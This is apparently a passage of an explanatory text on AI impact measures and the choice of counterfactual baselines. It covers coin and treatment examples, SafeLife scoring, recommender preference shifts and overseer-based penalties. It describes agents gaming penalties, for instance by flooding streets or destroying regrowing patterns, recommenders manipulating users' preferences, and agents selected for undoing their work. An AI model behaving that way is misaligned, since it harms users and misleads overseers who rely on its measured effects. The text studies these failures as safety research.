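(0.01 × 0.001) / (0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.91

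Given X, it stays close to 0.01. If one of the variables is whether the streets are wet, R is about 0.9 even if the AI does nothing, and the AI could lower R by flooding the streets.

An intervention avoids this because the AI imagines that something external blocks the signal and leaves everything else as it was, so the chance of a storm remains 1%. Armstrong and Levinstein use conditioning for simplicity. The two methods give the same result if nothing that makes the switch fail also affects the variables, so designers who condition on ¬X need a switch whose failures are independent of the weather and everything else on the list.

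A replay keeps every chance event as it happened and changes only the switch. If the day was dry, it is dry in the replay too, whereas an intervention still allows a 1% chance of a storm. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes a replay as asking what would have happened "in this very episode". It warns that two plausible simulations can still make a bad comparison if hidden background conditions differ between them.

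### A coin at every step

A gridworld with one coin shows how much the measured deviation depends on this choice. A fair coin lands heads or tails at every step, and the deviation is 1 if it differs from the coin in the baseline and 0 if it matches. The agent can leave the coin alone, jam it at heads, or turn it over each time it lands. The table gives the average deviation per step for a baseline with fresh tosses and for one that replays the same tosses. The last column gives the change in the probability of heads.

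| What the agent does | Fresh tosses | Same tosses replayed | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Jams the coin at heads | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Turns over every toss | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

If the coin is tossed separately in each run, two runs differ half the time even if the agent is idle. Worse, nothing the agent does to the coin changes the penalty. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong describes the related problem that the stepwise penalty partly measures the environment's own randomness in a world with chance events.

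Replaying the tosses and comparing probabilities both assign zero impact to an idle agent. Only replaying the tosses assigns any impact to the agent that turns every coin over, because that agent changes each result but not the probability of heads.

Replaying chance events also doesn't solve the weather problem, because the robot's motor changes the starting conditions and the two worlds drift apart even if every chance event is the same in both. Of the three comparisons in the table, only the one between probabilities would leave out that drift.

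### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Suppose each coin decides whether a particular patient lives. Turning over all the coins kills everyone who would have recovered and saves everyone who would have died. The number of deaths stays about the same, so comparing probabilities shows no impact.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a more realistic case. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The table shows what happens to 100 patients under each treatment, assuming that treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered without treatment and patients who would not.

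| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80 | 80 |
| Die | 20 | 20 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |

Both treatments cut the death rate from 50% to 20%, so a penalty based on probabilities is the same for both. Richens and his co-authors say doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would have lived.

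Their measure of harm compares each patient's outcome with the outcome under a default action and counts only losses. With U for the patient's utility:

harm = average of max(0, U under the default − U under the action)

If recovery is worth 1 and death 0, the harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The agent then maximizes U − λ × harm, which has the same form as the impact penalty. Averaging before taking the difference would give a loss of zero for both treatments, because the average patient gains from either one. The default action can be something other than inaction. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo for judging whether a medicine does harm, and standard clinical practice for judging whether a doctor was negligent.

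Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. A trial would show 50% survival without treatment and 80% with either drug. Those figures are consistent with a drug harming anywhere from 0 to 20 patients per hundred, since the 20 who die under treatment might all have died or all have recovered without it. Determining that one drug harms 0 and the other harms 10 requires knowing how the drugs work.

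Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that comparing patients one by one can also lead decisions round in a circle. They use a hypothetical example with three options for latent tuberculosis:

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die | 5/6 keep the latent infection |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively drug-resistant disease | 1/2 recover with side effects |
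| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get a less resistant form | 1/6 recover without side effects |

Patients rank extensively resistant disease just above death, the less resistant form above that, and latent infection higher still. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, so a hospital that wants at least as many patients to benefit as to suffer starts prescribing them. It then switches to weak antibiotics, because at least half of patients do better on those than on strong ones. But between two thirds and five sixths of patients would have done better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics.

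The hospital goes wrong because it changes its default after each switch. If it always compared each drug with no treatment, each would have one fixed score and no circle could arise. This favours the inaction baseline, which stays the same for the whole episode, over baselines that restart after each action or reward. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utility, which never produces a circle but doesn't distinguish the two treatments in the earlier example.

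Counting harm case by case has a larger problem over long periods. Suppose an AI's deliveries delay a few cars by a second each, and ten years later traffic has changed so much that accidents happen to different people. If a thousand people die with the AI and a thousand die without it, but almost none of them are the same people, the AI counts as having harmed nearly a thousand people even though it made the roads no more dangerous. Case-by-case comparison therefore seems right for a contained decision, such as one patient's treatment, while distant effects call for comparing probabilities.

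### Simulators that are always right

Krakovna and colleagues mostly avoided these choices in their gridworld tests. Their method of estimating reachability assumes a deterministic environment, where an intervention and a replay give the same result. They also gave the agent a perfect model of what follows a no-op, and left computing the baseline without a model to later work. They list the simulator as one obstacle to using more complex environments. Their 2020 agents learned the effects of no-ops from experience, but in a small gridworld. SafeLife, a later benchmark, again relies on simulated runs.

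An agent that uses the inaction baseline with a learned model has to predict every step since the start. Suppose the model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake. Its predicted do-nothing state then has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of being right at the end of a 20-step episode like the one in Vase, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance after 1,000 steps. The stepwise baseline needs only a short prediction from a state the agent has just observed. The agent's observations also become less useful for the inaction baseline over time, because the agent keeps changing the world they come from.

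### A feed of random posts

A recommender system chooses which posts or videos to show a user. If it learns to maximize clicks over a long period, it has an incentive to shift users' preferences towards content that is easier to supply or makes their clicks easier to predict. To penalize these shifts, a designer has to know how the preferences would have changed without the recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate those changes from data in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

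They compare the user's preferences with the user's initial preferences, which correspond to the starting-state baseline. They also compare them with how the preferences would have changed if a recommender had shown content at random, and they call these changes natural preference shifts. Ideally, they would compare with a user who could look through all the content unaided, but no such data exist. A random feed at least removes the system's influence over what people see. However, the simulated users still have to pick something from it, so the reference isn't a world in which they don't use a feed at all.

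Preferences are hidden, so the method infers them from records of what earlier recommenders showed and what users chose. It assumes that users choose by a known rule, which makes them more likely to pick items that match their preferences. The designers train a neural network to predict a user's next preferences, using the user's next choice to check each prediction. They can then simulate the user's choices under a different recommender, one step at a time.

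Existing users pose a further problem because earlier recommenders have already influenced them. To "turn back time", Carroll and colleagues use one network to estimate a user's initial preferences from their later choices, and another to predict how those preferences would have developed under a random feed from the first day. This combines replay with intervention, because it keeps what was inferred about the user from the data but simulates new choices.

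The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. Each preference and each item was a point on a circle, and an item was worth more to a user the closer it was to their preference. The users started near 130 degrees, and with a random feed most drifted towards 80 degrees. A recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement drove them towards 270 degrees, where their choices were most predictable. The penalized version valued the items users chose under their current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have had with a random feed, and maximized the sum of the three values.

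The table gives these values for two recommenders trained on the learned user model. "True" values come from the simulated users' real preferences, and "estimated" values from the learned model.

| Recommender | Values | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | True | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 |
| No penalty | Estimated | 6.49 | −0.80 | 1.48 |
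| With penalty | True | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |
| With penalty | Estimated | 5.78 | 4.94 | 4.41 |

The penalty lowered engagement by about one point, and the recommended items then suited the preferences users would have had without the manipulation. The learned model also ranked the two recommenders correctly overall.

The last column is less reassuring, because the estimate was almost exact for the penalized recommender but had the wrong sign for the manipulative one (1.48, when the true value was −1.83). The estimate was therefore worst for the system that had moved people furthest from the world that never happened, and the error made that system look safer than it was. Such estimates might be good enough for a designer who only wants to choose between two recommenders, but not for one who wants to set a limit on acceptable influence.

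The test was also easier than a real one would be. In half of the recorded histories, the recommender had shown the random feed 80% of the time, so the network was trained on plenty of data from something close to the reference world. A commercial platform's records would mostly come from recommenders built to hold attention. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real people's preferences probably change in more complex ways, and that they designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would manipulate users. Their predictions were also somewhat worse when they estimated what a particular user's preferences would have been.

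A platform could check some of this by showing a random feed to a small group of new users. It could then learn the average effect of an intervention without needing a user model, but not what any particular member of the main group would have come to like. It would also miss effects that spread between people, since users with random feeds would still talk to friends with ordinary ones.

Even a perfect estimate wouldn't show which changes in preferences are acceptable. The penalty also discourages a recommender from helping someone develop a taste for opera that a random feed wouldn't have produced. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and finds that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious.

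### Learning to replay what happened

Several papers from 2026 try to learn replays from data. They use world models, which are learned simulators that predict what will follow an action. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that ordinary records alone can't be enough, no matter how large the data set or how accurate the model.

Its example resembles the coin that the agent turns over. One action produces a number U, drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. The other produces U in one possible world and 1 − U in another. Each action produces evenly spread numbers in both worlds, so the records look the same. But if one action produced 0.9, the other would have produced 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, makes the same point with a bell-shaped distribution.

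A replay therefore needs an extra assumption. *Counterfactual World Models* assumes that the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces, like a boat's engine and the current. The estimate is then:

missing outcome ≈ observed outcome + prediction for the other action − prediction for the actual action

Suppose the model predicts that a boat heading north will travel 10 metres north, but the boat ends up 10 metres north and 3 metres east. With the engine off, the model would predict no movement. The current would have pushed the boat east anyway, so the estimate for the world where the engine stayed off is 0 metres north and 3 metres east. If the impact penalty used this estimate, it would cover the 10 metres north but not the 3 metres east.

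In tests on four simulated systems, the models explained 38–46% of the variation in the true missing outcomes without this correction and 86–96% with it. The correction works over short periods, before the boat's new position exposes it to a different current. It can fail when the disturbance changes how strongly the action works, as with a worn motor. It can also fail when objects collide, which is a serious limit for an impact measure because many side effects, such as a robot knocking over a vase, are collisions. If the other action really turns U into 1 − U, the correction's average squared error is four times that of ignoring the observed outcome and guessing the mean.

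*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) uses replays to train agents not to mistake luck for skill. Its example is an imaginary planet with three suns, whose chaotic motion brings deadly heat and cold. Someone who took shelter a day late could ask whether going earlier would have helped. Simulating the suns' motion from scratch would be very hard, and errors would build up, but the person already knows how the suns moved and can reuse that record.

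They tested this on a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over cacti and ducks under birds. A model that edited the recorded game reproduced the obstacles with about a quarter of the error of one that generated the next frame from scratch (2.34 against 9.57). Agents trained with the edited games hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for agents trained with an ordinary world model. The second figure varied so much between training runs that the size of the gap is uncertain.

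Kim and colleagues prove that their training method stays unbiased with any causal model that fits the environment's probabilities, even if the model matches up the missing outcomes wrongly. An impact penalty based on replays lacks this guarantee because it depends on the matching. A wrong match could make treatment 2 look as harmless as treatment 1, although treatment 2 kills ten patients in a hundred who would have recovered untreated.

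Their examples are also alike in that the player's actions don't affect the part that is hard to predict. The suns move the same way whether or not anyone takes shelter, and jumping doesn't change where the game places its cacti. A record of the suns or cacti can therefore be used for the world that never happened too. But a robot's motor warms the air, which can change the weather, so after six weeks a record of the weather can't be used this way.

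## Scoring an agent against a run without it

An evaluator with a simulator can run it once with the agent and once without, then compare the results, so they don't have to predict what the world would be like without the agent. They can also use the comparison only to grade the agent and leave it out of the agent's reward. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a benchmark that works this way.

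### Dots that live and die

SafeLife is a grid game that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Every square is alive or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At each time step, a dead square with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living square with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies. All other squares stay as they are.

Under these rules, only some patterns recover from damage. A two-by-two block of living squares never changes by itself. If the agent removes one of the four and leaves, the empty square has three living neighbours, so it comes back to life. Three living squares in a row form a "blinker", which keeps alternating between a row and a column. If the agent removes one from the end of the row, the remaining two have only one living neighbour each, so both die. An evaluator therefore has to let the board run for a while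 before judging the damage.

The agent can move in four directions and can add or remove a dot next to it. It earns three points for each dot it adds to a blue goal square, one point for each red dot it removes and one point for reaching the exit. Green patterns located among these targets don't affect its reward, and the benchmark tests whether the agent leaves them alone.

Some levels also have spawners, which create new life at random. The yellow patterns they produce soon grow back if the agent disturbs them. In one type of level, the agent only has to walk to the exit. The green area is easier to walk through, but a careful agent would cross the yellow area because the green patterns would not recover.

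### A thousand later states from each run

When the agent's episode ends after t steps, the evaluator lets the board run for another thousand steps and records every state. It then takes a fresh copy of the starting board, advances it t steps without any action by the agent, and records the next thousand states. From each recording, the evaluator calculates the proportion of time that each square holds life of a given colour. The side-effect score measures the difference between the two sets of proportions.

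Averaging prevents differences in timing from counting as damage. Suppose an agent destroys a blinker and rebuilds it one step out of phase. At any step, one run shows a row and the other a column, so four squares differ. Over a thousand steps, the centre is always alive in both runs and the four squares around it are alive half the time, so the averages are the same. Averaging also helps with spawners, because two random patterns rarely match at any one step but can have similar averages.

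This works only if one long run goes through roughly the same mix of states as many separate runs would, a property called ergodicity. Wainwright and Eckersley argue that SafeLife comes close enough, because its patterns quickly settle, oscillate or regrow. Elections don't have this property. If Alice wins in one run and Bob in the other, the two runs will differ in who holds office on every one of a thousand recorded days, even if the agent didn't affect the result.

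Some noise remains in SafeLife too. On a board with spawners, two runs without an agent still differ by about 10% of the average number of random squares. The gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of states, so reducing it to 1% would take 100,000 states.

The benchmark compares the averages using the earth-mover distance, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other if each were a heap of earth. Moving one dot by one square adds about 0.20 to the distance, and moving it by five squares adds 0.76. Creating or deleting a dot adds 1, so moving a pattern slightly counts for much less than erasing it.

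### What the penalty did to the yellow patterns

Wainwright and Eckersley trained some agents on points alone and others with a simple impact penalty. The penalized agents lost λ points for every square that changed from its starting value, and got the points back if they restored the square. This is a starting-state baseline, so it doesn't require simulating anything. They didn't use the side-effect score, which compares a run with the agent to a run without it, in training.

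The table shows some of the results, averaged over 100 levels that each agent played ten times. Scores are fractions of the maximum possible for the level.

| Task | λ | Task performance | Side effects on green | Side effects on yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, no spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | none present |
| Create patterns, no spawners | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | none present |
| Remove patterns, no spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | none present |
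| Remove patterns, no spawners | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | none present |
| Remove patterns, with spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Remove patterns, with spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Remove patterns, with spawners | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Remove patterns, with spawners | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without spawners, the penalty reduced the damage to green patterns by 30–40% and only slightly reduced the agents' performance. With spawners, a penalty of 0.5 raised the side effects on yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. Random differences alone would give about 0.1, so the agent without a penalty hardly affected the yellow patterns. The penalized agent destroyed them as they grew, because each new dot was a change from the starting state.

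This is interference, as in the sushi restaurant. The agent's own penalty could not have revealed it, because the penalty counted every yellow dot the agent destroyed as an improvement. The side-effect score revealed the damage because it used the run without the agent as its baseline, and yellow patterns keep growing in that run. An evaluator therefore learns more from a score whose baseline differs from the penalty's.

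The last row shows why the benchmark reports performance alongside side effects. At a penalty of 1.5, the agent caused almost no damage and did almost no work. In the levels where the agent only had to reach the exit, even a penalty of 0.1 cut the success rate from 64% to 6.7%, while side effects on green patterns stayed about the same (0.62 without the penalty and 0.65 with it).

### A grade outside the reward

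If the evaluator scores the agent after the episode and never adds the score to the reward, the agent gains nothing by moving the world back towards the baseline. In the Vase gridworld, the agent with no penalty left the rescued vase alone, and scoring the agent afterwards would not have changed its behavior.

The score could still be misleading, because the vase breaks in the run without the agent. If the score counted the vase, an agent that put it back on the belt would score higher than one that kept it safe. SafeLife's main safety score avoids this by counting only green squares, which are not part of the task. Game designers can mark those squares with a colour, but outside a game somebody would have to decide which effects belong to the task.

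A misleading side-effect score does no harm to the agent's behaviour until somebody acts on it. Suppose a company trains fifty robots that do a job equally well, but two of them undo their work afterwards. If the company sells the model with the lowest score, it will choose one of those two, even though it never rewarded undoing work. A single round of selection is weaker than a penalty because the company can only choose among habits that training happened to produce. But if the company repeats this for many rounds, each time keeping the settings that gave the lowest score, the effect approaches that of training on the score.

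Wainwright and Eckersley also want the score used only for testing, mainly because agents trained on it would overfit. Such an agent might learn to spare green squares without learning to avoid side effects in general. They call the choice of a baseline for training an unsolved problem.

SafeLife's task reward gives some protection even if a designer trains on such a score, because the agent loses its points when it undoes its work. Suppose the agent in Vase lost its 50 points when it put the vase back on the belt. With the earlier penalty of 0.5 points per step and four steps until the vase broke, rescuing the vase and putting it back would earn 50 − 50 − 2 = −2 points, which is worse than doing nothing. This holds for any penalty above zero. But, like rewarding the agent for every step the task stays done, this protects only the effects that the reward covers.

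Later researchers have kept training and testing apart to different degrees. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) trains an agent to preserve its attainable utility for one extra goal and tests it with SafeLife. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) uses the side-effect information that SafeLife can supply at each step to train a separate safety agent, which is meant to work across tasks. The paper then reports the end-of-episode score on environments not used in training. Testing on new environments shows whether the agent has merely memorized particular boards, but it could still have learned which kinds of square the evaluators count.

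### Better or worse than no agent

SafeLife's score counts changes whether they are good or bad. Marklund and colleagues judge how good an outcome is by comparing it with the world without the agent. Their baseline value, V∅, is the total discounted reward that the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent and people carry on as before. The reward represents what the designer really wants. An agent is detrimental if it does worse than V∅.

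A robot that knocks over a vase is detrimental but hardly catastrophic, so the definition needs a second reference point. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is the expected reward from a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Formally, these events follow the probability distribution with the shortest description as a computer program, and they are independent of the designer's reward. An agent's performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if:

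V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

At η = 1, the agent has done no better than events that ignore what people want.

In a gridworld example, the state of the world is a position on a 48-by-48 grid with one especially good square and one especially bad one. People have already moved the world close to the good square and would keep moving it closer without the agent. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting position and 3.7 from the expected improvement. The orthogonal value is 0, because good and bad squares cancel out on average. Performance of 3.9 or lower is therefore 0.5-catastrophic.

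An agent that froze the world in its starting state would score about 4.1, losing 47% of the baseline value, although it destroyed nothing that already existed. A starting-state baseline would record no change. If an agent brought the world to the good square sooner than people could, it would score above 7.8. This definition would count that as a benefit, whereas an impact measure could count it as a deviation. Even if an agent were trained on V, it would have no reason to undo a success. But calculating V requires the designer's true reward, which impact measures are meant to work without. Marklund and colleagues intend the definition for theoretical analysis.

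They use a Minecraft example to argue that the fall from baseline to orthogonal value should be called catastrophic. A player has spent a long time building a city, and the designer adds an AI to help. One very simple distribution fills each of a billion cells at random with one of 440 kinds of block, and another fills them all with air. The city is lost in both cases, but the result is still better than the worst case, which for a designer with a phobia might be a city of giant spiders. The definition therefore suits an AI that pursues some unrelated goal, which is the usual worry, and not one that sets out to do harm.

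V is limited because it averages over possible outcomes. Suppose an agent in the gridworld has a 1% chance of reducing the value to 0 and otherwise raises it to 8.0. Its expected performance is 0.99 × 8.0 = 7.92, which is above the baseline value, so the agent doesn't count as catastrophic for any η. Anyone worried about rare disasters would also have to look at the spread of outcomes.

The scale also depends on how well things would go without the agent. If an asteroid were about to destroy most of what people value, V∅ might be only 0.5. A loss of 0.25 would then be as catastrophic, by this definition, as a loss of 3.9 in the original example.

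### One action at a time

Other recent methods do put a penalty into the agent's decisions, but compare a single action with a default. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* uses the stepwise baseline, to avoid penalizing one action repeatedly. The agent imagines N random goals and learns Qᵢ(s, a), an estimate of how well it could do at goal i after taking action a in state s. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is:

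(1/N) · Σᵢ |min(0, Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅))|

The tests are based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent has to reach a goal quickly, and smashing a vat can open a shorter route. In the simplest level, the penalty raised the share of vats left intact from 4% to 99.5%. When a person was in the vat, the agent without a penalty freed them 98.7% of the time, but only because the vat was in its way. With the penalty, the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. It rose to 99.8% when the agent was also rewarded for improving the trapped person's situation, which it estimates from its own experience of being stuck in vats.

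The agent rescues a trapped person by smashing a vat. In a run without the agent, the vat stays whole and the person stays trapped. An evaluator who only counted differences from that run would record two changes, the smashed vat and the freed person, even though freeing the person was the goal. The agent can't undo the rescue because the vat can't be repaired, so the tests can't show whether the stepwise baseline was the better choice.

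*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the imagined goals with "overseers", which can be any functions that give each action a numerical score, including smaller language models. The default action a₀(s) might be to do nothing, to defer, or to take whichever action scores lowest on a known measure of harm. The penalty is:

Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀(s))|

Here qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The agent takes the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is the agent's own score for the action.

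Suppose a coding agent's default is to ask the user, which three overseers each score at 5. A small fix gets 6, 5 and 5, so its penalty is 1. Rewriting the whole program gets 9, 1 and 2, for a penalty of 4 + 4 + 3 = 11. The agent itself values asking at 0, the fix at 7 and the rewrite at 10. With λ = 0.1, it chooses the rewrite (8.9 against 6.9 for the fix). With λ = 0.5, it chooses the fix (6.5 against 4.5 for the rewrite), and with λ above 7, it asks the user. The overseer that gave the rewrite a 9 adds as much to its penalty as the one that gave it a 1, because the formula penalizes scores above the default's as much as scores below it.

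This method needs only scores for the actions available now, not a prediction of the world without the agent. But each comparison starts from a world the agent has already changed. Two hundred small edits could each get a low penalty and together leave the program unrecognizable. An evaluator could detect this by comparing the final code with a copy saved on the first day. If only the agent edits the code, that copy is exactly what would exist without the agent. If colleagues edit it too, the evaluator would also have to work out what they would have written without the agent.
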